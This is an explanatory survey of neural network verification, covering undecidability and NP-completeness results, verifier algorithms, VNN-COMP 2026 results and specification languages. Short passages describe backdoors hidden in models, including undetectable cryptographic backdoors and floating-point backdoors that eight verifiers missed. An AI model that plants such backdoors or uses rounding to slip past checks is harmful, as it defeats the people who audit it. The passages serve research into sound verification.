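In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable, which means that no algorithm answers it correctly for all programs. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The theorem covers only questions about a program's inputs and outputs, not, for example, the length of its text.

The sorting routine shows why the theorem holds. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program P, whether P ever stops. From any P, one can build this program:

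```
Q(list) = run P, ignore its result, then return sort(list)
```

Suppose a program Q runs another program P and then sorts a list. If P stops, Q sorts every list correctly, and if P runs forever, Q never returns anything. An algorithm that could determine whether any given program sorts correctly could therefore determine whether P stops by examining Q. Such an algorithm can't exist, because no algorithm can determine whether any given program stops.

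The theorem does not rule out proving a particular program correct, as the proof for insertion sort does. Engineers choose which programs they write, and they have no reason to write one like Q. If they cannot prove a program correct, they can keep rewriting it until a proof succeeds.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem that any non-trivial alignment property is undecidable for AI systems that can carry out any computation. This is true of such systems as a class, but the same is true of operating-system kernels, and the seL4 kernel has a proof of correctness. The paper also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system may be safe even if a given logical framework contains no proof that it is. Developers could respond by using only systems that have a proof, though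 they would then reject some safe ones.

### Why ReLU networks are decidable

The networks in the standard results are feed-forward, which means that they have no loops. Each node runs exactly once, so a finite formula can describe the whole computation. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, translates a ReLU node with inputs x₁ to xₘ, weights a₁ to aₘ, an added constant b and output y as follows:

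z = b + a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ, and either (z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

The formulas for all the nodes, together with the specification, make up one statement about real numbers that uses only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. Logicians have algorithms that decide whether any such statement is true. Many properties fit this form, for example that a network is locally robust, that it sorts lists of a fixed length, that its loan decisions do not change with the applicant's gender, or that it gives the same answers as the larger network it is meant to replace.

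The result depends on the activation function. If a network can also use smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which involve exponentials, nobody knows whether a general algorithm exists. Bollig presents a proof from 2023 that this question is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed about arithmetic with exponentials. Tarski's problem was still open when Bollig's notes appeared in April 2026.

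Decidability has little practical importance in either field. A real computer stores numbers with finitely many digits, so trying every input could in principle settle any question about a feed-forward network. The same holds for a program on a machine with finite memory. A decidable question has an algorithm that always finishes, but it may take longer than the age of the universe.

### From 3-SAT to a neural network

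Complexity theory deals with how long such algorithms take. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for all. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast algorithm exists. One NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form like "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃".

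In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an early verifier for neural networks. They also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input that meets given linear conditions makes a ReLU network produce an output that meets given linear conditions. In verification, such an input is usually a counterexample to the property being checked.

The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a network. Bollig gives a version in which each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each clause becomes a small piece of network:

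clause(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃).

This equals 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. For a negated variable, 1 − x replaces x. The network sums the results, so with k clauses the total is k only if every clause is true.

The inputs are real numbers, however, and setting all of them to 0.5 would satisfy every clause of every formula. A second piece of network prevents this:

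bool(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5.

The output of a bool gadget is zero only when its input x is 0 or 1. The specification then asks for an input that makes every bool output zero and the clause outputs sum to k, the number of clauses. Such an input exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Each ReLU node is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. Once it is fixed which nodes are on and which are off, the network is a linear function and a computer can quickly test whether it has a counterexample, so this on/off pattern serves as the certificate. A network with 300 ReLU nodes has 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, although many may be impossible. Proving that a property holds means ruling out a counterexample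 in every pattern. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) classifies several forms of robustness as co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions where "no" has the short certificate.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with one output and a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output). They extended this result in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) to networks in which no node has more than two inputs with non-zero weights.

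Making networks narrow does not help much either. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show that verification is NP-complete for networks with many layers, four nodes per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Their proof encodes the values of all the variables as the base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. Leaving out 0 and 2 creates gaps between the valid numbers, which are needed because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously and cannot jump from one answer to another at a single point. Another part of the network outputs zero only close to valid numbers, so that no other input can pass as a solution. With one node per layer, verification takes polynomial time, and the cases of two and three are open.

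None of this explains why machine learning lags behind software, because the same reduction works for programs. A program without loops can evaluate a 3-SAT formula with a few `if` statements, so checking such programs is NP-hard too. Yet chip designers and users of bounded model checking solve such problems every day. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and human designs seldom resemble them. We need experiments with verifiers to find out whether trained networks do.

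### Recurrent networks and transformers

Verification can become undecidable again when a network reads texts of varying length, as language models do. A recurrent network, an older design for text, reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same layer at each step. As Albarghouthi points out, the number of steps equals the length of the input, so every run stops. But Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether some input sequence makes its output reach a given threshold. Sequences have no maximum length, so a search through them may never end.

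Today's large language models are transformers, whose main operation is attention, in which each position in a text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, and asked whether a given one accepts any text. Many verification tasks include this question. For instance, showing that a filter never accepts a forbidden pattern means showing that no text both contains the pattern and passes the filter.

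| Limits on the transformer | Difficulty of deciding whether it accepts any text |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Precision grows slowly (logarithmically) with the length of the text | Undecidable |
| At most n symbols, with n written as a row of n marks | NP-complete |
| At most n symbols, with n written as a binary number | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Any length, but a fixed number of bits per value | Decidable, and NEXPTIME-hard |

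NEXPTIME is a class like NP, except that checking a certificate can take exponential time. Its hardest problems have been proved to have no fast algorithm, which is believed but unproven for the hardest problems in NP. It matters how n is written because complexity theory measures time against the length of the input, and a binary number with 20 digits can represent a length of a million symbols.

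The undecidability proofs in the table use a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions, while practical models set the weights with softmax. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) cites a newer proof by Sälzer and others that the question is also undecidable for two-layer softmax transformers, and lists the one-layer case as open. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) describes transformers as "largely out of reach" of current verification tools.

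Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer (chain of thought). Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that transformers that do this can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them as it does to programs. Real models have a maximum text length and a fixed number of bits per value, which makes the questions decidable again, but answering them usually takes far too much computation to be practical. The theoretical advantage of neural networks therefore disappears for the most widely used models.

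### Invariants and modules

A better explanation for the lag is that programmers usually know why their programs should work. A proof often rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step of a computation. In a loop-based insertion sort, one invariant is that the elements handled so far are in order and none is missing. Once somebody has stated this, a short argument shows that it holds after any number of steps.

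Programs also consist of modules. The proof for `sort` used two facts about `insert` and otherwise ignored how `insert` works. This greatly reduces the amount of checking. A program that makes 300 yes-or-no choices can have 2^300 (about 10^90) paths through it. If it consists of ten modules with 30 choices each, and somebody has stated what each module guarantees to the others, ten separate checks cover about 10^10 paths in total.

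Two small networks in Bollig's notes show the difference that a known design makes. They have the same shape, with two inputs and three ReLU nodes:

```
A(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

B(x₁, x₂) = 0.24 · ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)
          + 0.84 · ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)
          + 0.97 · ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07
```

Network A provably returns the larger of its inputs, because its last two terms always add up to x₂ and its first term adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. Network B looks more like a product of training. In three examples that Bollig lists, its output is close to the larger input: 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. But B returns 107.9 for 100 and 0, and 0.07 for −5 and −3. With three nodes, one can find such failures by checking at most eight on-off patterns, but nothing in B shows whether it was meant to handle negative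 numbers.

Networks A and B are both neural networks, so the missing explanation is a result of training, not of networks as such. Bollig also builds a transformer by hand that recognises sorted sequences. In the first layer, each position compares its number with the largest so far and raises a flag if its number is smaller. In the second layer, the last position checks for any flags. This short argument proves the transformer correct for sequences of every length, even though no algorithm can do the same for all transformers. Similarly, a sorting routine can be proved correct despite Rice's theorem.

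How far effort could make up for the missing record depends on whether there is something to recover. Claude proved 123 libraries free of crashes by working out enough of their invariants from machine code. The programmers had not written those invariants down, but they had reasons for what they wrote. A trained network may work for reasons that fit into a short argument, or it may depend on a very large number of small statistical regularities that do not. Interpretability researchers try to find out which, and other researchers design networks from the start to be easier to prove things about.

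In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient method can find. No efficient tool can therefore be guaranteed to expose everything in every model. The result concerns models that somebody has tampered with on purpose, so it does not show that ordinary training produces behaviour hidden this well.

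### Tasks without a specification

For many tasks, the lack of a specification is a deeper obstacle, and better verifiers cannot remove it. A complete specification would make the network unnecessary. Suppose a program `right(x, y)` returned "yes" exactly when y was the correct label for the picture x. A classifier could then try "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" and return whichever label `right` accepted. This classifier would be perfect, and a trained network could improve on it only in speed. Bollig makes a similar remark about recognising cats and dogs.

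This argument works only when there are few possible answers. When there are very many, it can be easy to check whether an answer meets a specification but hard to find one that does. A proof assistant, for example, checks a mathematical proof quickly but cannot find one by trying all possible texts. Nobody has to verify a network that writes proofs, because the proof assistant can check each proof. Verification is most needed for networks whose individual answers no program can check.

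Engineers chose to verify kernels and compilers partly because these have well-defined tasks. A single product may contain some components that have such tasks and others that don't. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues suggest that a car's vision software may be intrinsically unverifiable against the properties that matter for safety. They think that engineers can in principle formulate suitable properties for other parts, such as the route-planning software.

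### Proven inputs and inputs met in use

Even a true and exact theorem may cover few of the inputs a network will receive. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a network to steer a small robotic car along a track of Lego road plates. The network had about 234,000 weights and learned from 385 photographs to mark the centre of the track. The team tried to prove local robustness, which here means that slightly altering a photograph would move the mark only slightly.

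Several tools failed because they did not support the network's operations. One that worked computed limits on where the network could place the mark horizontally in an example photograph 112 pixels wide. When every pixel could change by up to 0.001 on the network's input scale, the limits were 9 and 107. With changes of up to 0.01, they covered the whole width. Bukhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but it does not establish this, because the tool computes outer limits, which can be much wider than the range of positions the network produces.

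A successful proof would also have covered very little. If the input scale runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step between the usual 256 brightness levels. If the car moved a few millimetres, a new photograph would almost certainly fall outside the proven sets around all 385 old ones. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that such verification gives no real guarantee for unseen data. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise hold that robustness at individual points is not evidence that a whole vehicle is robust.

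More effort can enlarge the proven sets, for example to cover changes in lighting, but for pictures the specification problem arises again. A program can often check whether its proof covers an input, for instance whether a file is shorter than 64 MB, but no such check exists for street scenes. An aircraft collision-avoidance network has only a few inputs, which are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can state the permitted range of each, and a single theorem can cover every combination of inputs within those ranges. The aircraft's ordinary software can then reject any reading outside them, and the remaining difficulty is the computing time the proof takes.

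## Neural network verifiers and their results in competition

A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every allowed input or to find a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. Verifiers start with estimates that are quick to compute and break the problem into cases only where the estimates are too rough.

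### A worked example with two ReLUs

A small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 2.5.

The crudest form of bound propagation uses intervals. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. h₂ has the same bounds, so y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. Intervals ignore the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. They cannot both reach 2, because h₁ does so only if x₂ is 1 and h₂ only if x₂ is −1.

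Linear bounds keep this information. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2), so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both nodes gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x₂ cancels out and the limit drops from 4 to 3, which is still above 2.5.

The remaining step is to split on the signs of the two ReLU inputs:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, so y = h₂ ≤ 2. The sign of x₁ − x₂ doesn't matter.
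- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The linear bound on h₂ now gives only y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, so this case needs a second split.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Three cases cover all the inputs, and y is at most 2 in each, which proves the specification. y reaches this limit when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so that input would be a counterexample if the specification were y ≤ 1.5.

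Two ReLUs have four on-off patterns, and n ReLUs can have 2^n. All of these patterns occur if each ReLU reads a different input that may be positive or negative. In the example, an easily computed bound ruled out two patterns at once. A verifier also doesn't need to split a node whose input keeps the same sign for all allowed network inputs, which researchers call a stable node. How long a verifier takes depends largely on how many nodes are unstable and how many patterns it can rule out together.

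### Reluplex, CROWN, and branch and bound

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It looks for a counterexample, and at first ignores the link between each ReLU's input and output. In the example, it would search for y above 2.5 and might start from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 1.3. All the linear equations hold, but h₁ should be 1. Reluplex repairs such mismatches one at a time. If it raises x₂ to 0.3 to make h₁ correct, x₁ − x₂ falls to 0.7 and h₂ is further off than before. Reluplex splits on a node's sign only when repairs to that node keep failing.

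*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) groups Reluplex with the methods that hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. Another such method, mixed-integer programming, gives every ReLU an extra variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. These solvers are complete but slow on large networks.

CROWN and its successors compute linear bounds like the one in the example for whole networks. They start from the output and replace each layer's values with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs are left. When z can have either sign, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound for ReLU(z). Setting α = 0.5 at both nodes of the example network gives y ≥ x₁ ≥ −1, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. α-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically to make the bounds as tight as possible. The computation is mostly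 matrix arithmetic, so it runs fast on graphics processors.

Verifiers organise the splitting by branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, computes bounds for each, drops the cases that the bounds settle and splits the rest. β-CROWN extends the bound calculation to include the sign assumptions of each case, and a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. For networks with only a few inputs, verifiers often split the input ranges instead of the signs.

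The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network computes it. If a node's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the node is stable and outputs z. The expression ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. The tool ReluSplitter destabilises stable nodes in a similar way, making networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. Researchers use the resulting networks to test verifiers.

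### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow every layer, so it needs more computation as the network grows. Randomised smoothing treats the classifier as a black box. The user makes many copies of a picture, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, classifies the copies and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee for this method in 2019.

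Suppose the classifier would answer "pedestrian" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than one half. The majority answer then stays the same for every picture whose distance from the original is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

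The formula comes from the fastest rate at which p can fall as the picture changes. Nearby pictures have largely the same noisy copies, so p cannot drop abruptly. It drops fastest if the "pedestrian" answers all lie on one side of a flat boundary and the picture moves straight towards that boundary. At distance d the share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is the smallest share possible for any classifier. In the example, the share is still at least 91% at a distance of 0.5 and cannot fall to one half before R.

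On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 is enough to change one colour value of one pixel from zero to full brightness. Spread evenly over the 1.8 million colour values in a 1,000-by-600-pixel picture, the same distance allows each value to change by only about 0.0009, less than a quarter of one brightness level.

The guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. The user instead estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the user can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is about 1.9. Unlike a mathematical proof, both calculations carry a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 that an unlucky sample has made the radius too large.

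The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, not the original classifier. A car that relied on it would have to run its network many times on every camera frame, and noise strong enough to give a large radius makes the answers less accurate. But the method works on networks of any size and design.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020 researchers have compared verifiers in an annual contest, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 instances grouped into 24 benchmarks, and each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit.

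A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown". It lost 150 points for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, the best tool scored 100 and the others scored in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

| Rank | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or invalid answers |
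|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
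| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and comes from a team led by the University of Illinois. It solved 3,164 instances, or 93.8%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was only a few months old. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck solved 56 fewer instances than the winner and gave no answer that the organisers counted as wrong.

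Almost a third of the instances belong to one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights. Without it, the winner's share of solved instances falls from 93.8% to 90.9%. Finding a counterexample also counts as solving an instance, and more than a third of the winner's results were counterexamples. Some instances are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries α-CROWN bounds without splitting, solved 46% of the instances.

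Selection also made several image benchmarks harder than an ordinary sample, because their designers removed the pictures that a simple method could verify. Participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones enter the main track. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-designed seven of the 24. The results are therefore a good guide to which tools are strong, but they don't reliably indicate how often verification would succeed on an engineer's own network.

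### What the tools proved, and about which networks

These are the winner's results on eight of the benchmarks:

| Network | Weights | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
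| Wear of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

About two-thirds of the main track's instances concern some form of local robustness. The changes these instances allow are usually tiny. For the vision transformers, each colour value may change by one brightness level out of 255. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera may move by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

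Many of the other instances involve small safety constraints on networks with few inputs. The oldest come from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs and five inputs each. One property forbids the network from reporting "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). In other benchmarks, the verifier must check whether a controller keeps a drone stable, or whether predicted power flows stay within the grid's limits.

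Results on ACAS Xu show how much the algorithms have improved. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for dozens of them.

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but the winner proved every VGG-16 property and left 77 transformer instances unresolved. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most nodes stable. Transformers also multiply activations with one another and use softmax, which makes linear bounds on them looser. Even these transformers were simplified, with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60%.

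No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties of the traffic-sign networks, and the winner found counterexamples to 36 of them. These networks use only +1 and −1 for most of their weights, and the designers allowed changes of up to 15 brightness levels. The counterexamples are useful to an engineer because they show that the networks are fragile.

Proofs are hardest to get for accurate networks. One benchmark used six classifiers that researchers had trained to make verification easier. One of them correctly classified 83.5% of test pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN could prove that this classifier was both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 for 66.0% of the pictures. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the proven share fell to 60.3%, and more than twice as many runs timed out.

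*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, solving 2,575 instances from 16 benchmarks. The rise to 3,164 in 2026 mostly reflects a longer list of benchmarks, including the vision transformers and VGG-16, which had been in a secondary track. The number of tools grew from seven to 13, but the largest network was VGG-16 in both years.

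The largest language models have more than a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The benchmark closest in subject to language models is safeNLP. It tests, for example, whether a classifier recognises every rewording of the question "Are you a robot?" But a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

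### Wrong answers from verifiers

In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or invalid. NeuralSAT had 86 on safeNLP alone, which cancelled the points for its 963 correct results there. The count includes both false proofs and counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. An invalid counterexample is less dangerous than a false proof, because anyone can run the network on the proposed input and see that the network behaves as required.

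False proofs are harder to detect because the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances and received full marks, although the winner solved only 123 and ACT had solved 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. The vision-transformer benchmark's designers had already removed most images with counterexamples that a standard search could find, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's score is therefore not evidence that all 200 proofs are correct, though they may be.

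Benchmarks with known answers are a better test of verifiers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a ReLU network using the kind of construction that is used to prove verification NP-hard. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong or invalid answers on these networks, and CORA gave one. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find. It exposed bugs in three of the best-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, each of which had claimed to prove a false property.

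A verifier could attach a proof to each answer for a simpler program to check, as proof assistants do with their kernels. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) recommends this because verifying a mature verifier itself would be close to infeasible. Marabou can already produce such proofs. Its built-in checker is written in C++ and rounds its numbers, so researchers wrote a second checker in Imandra, a language with its own theorem prover, and proved it sound. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the Imandra checker uses exact arithmetic and runs more slowly. VNN-COMP's organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually but do not yet.

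### Exact theorems and rounded arithmetic

A proof that is correct in exact arithmetic may not hold for the network as it runs on a machine, because the machine rounds after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1. In 64-bit arithmetic it equals 1. The order of operations also matters. If a 32-bit program starts with 2^24 and adds 1 five hundred times, rounding removes every 1 and the sum stays at 2^24. If it adds the ones together first, the total is 2^24 + 500.

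Szász and colleagues built backdoors into a network that reads handwritten digits. They inserted nodes that compute sums whose results depend on the precision or the order of operations, and under chosen conditions these results switch the network to wrong answers. One altered network read 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The researchers tried eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All of them missed the backdoors that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order.

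The verifiers were right about the network in exact arithmetic. They failed as CompCert's proof did when its model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of numbers. Creating such a backdoor requires tampering with the weights, and the hardest order attack did not work in any of the eight computing environments that the team tested. But rounding can also defeat proofs about unaltered networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for pictures that break a proven guarantee through rounding alone.

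In 2025 the organisers of VNN-COMP came across counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They published two sets of results, one with exact checks and one that tolerated deviations of up to one millionth. SobolBox, which bases its claims of safety on samples and so cannot guarantee them, had 55 wrong answers under the exact checks and 437 with the tolerance. NNV went from none to 19. A tolerance changes the property being checked, so a proof of the original property and a counterexample to the relaxed one can both be correct. In 2026 the organisers set a single software version and required a counterexample to meet the specification exactly before it could overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference computation also rounds.

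A more direct approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding, with tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested several software verifiers on 912 verification problems of this kind, with a 15-minute limit on each. The most successful verifier, CBMC, solved 371. Across all the tools, most cases ended without a verdict, often because the tool ran out of time or memory, and 3% of the verdicts were wrong.

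Szász and colleagues expect that sound verification of a running network will need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed and known order of operations. Graphics processors do not normally guarantee such an order, because they add numbers in parallel and the software may use a different algorithm from one run to the next. Networks that compute with integers avoid much of this problem, since integer sums do not depend on the order, but verifying them requires different methods.

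### Languages for writing the specification

VNN-LIB, the standard file format for these problems, long had no precise definition of its own. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) describe the faults of the first version. It had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. It could describe only a single network with one input and one output, and it could not record whether the numbers were exact or rounded. It also had no semantics, meaning no rule for deriving the exact mathematical problem from a file, so nobody could prove that a verifier solved the right problem. Files could also be very long. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, one line of mathematics about the robustness of a network with 792 inputs became a couple of thousand lines in the format.

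Version 2.0, published in May 2026, has a grammar, number types and a formal semantics. Leaving out the line that states the version, the two-ReLU example looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float64 [2])
  (declare-output Y float64 [1]))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The file describes a counterexample as two inputs between −1 and 1 that make the output y exceed 2.5. If a verifier shows that no such inputs exist, it has proved that y never exceeds 2.5 for inputs in that range.

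The network is stored in a separate file in the ONNX format. This lets people verify the same file they will use in a product, but ONNX has no formal semantics either. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation of image networks, in one sentence without a formula. Roy and colleagues therefore listed what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each output computes, and defined VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They checked the consistency of the whole definition in the proof assistant Agda. Somebody still has to fill in the list for ONNX. A working group has been preparing a precise version of part of ONNX since 2024 but has announced no release date.

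All 24 benchmarks in the 2026 main track came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, though tools could still use the old one. A secondary track included properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network. One benchmark of this kind tested the ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, the requirement that an output move in one direction as an input grows. Five tools tried it, and four of them found counterexamples to all 50 instances.

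VNN-LIB is designed for verifiers to read, and two projects offer languages that are more convenient for people. CAISAR, from the French research agency CEA, lets a user write, for example, that two networks never differ by more than 0.125 for any five inputs between 0 and 1. A standard verifier expects one network, so CAISAR automatically builds a larger network that contains both and outputs the difference. Users must also trust this step, since a mistake in it would lead to a correct proof about the wrong network. CAISAR can pass such problems to nine verifiers, and can apply one property to every picture in a dataset. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues report in *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) that companies have used it on their own problems.

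Vehicle addresses what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Engineers think in speeds, distances and switch positions, but a network receives scaled numbers with no units. A yes-or-no input might be encoded as 1.0 or 0.0, but verifiers usually let it take any value from 0 to 1 to save time. They may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to nothing in the real system. In Vehicle, the user states the property in the engineer's terms and specifies how to convert them to the network's inputs, and a compiler produces the low-level problem for the verifier. Vehicle can also check before verification that lists of numbers have the right lengths.

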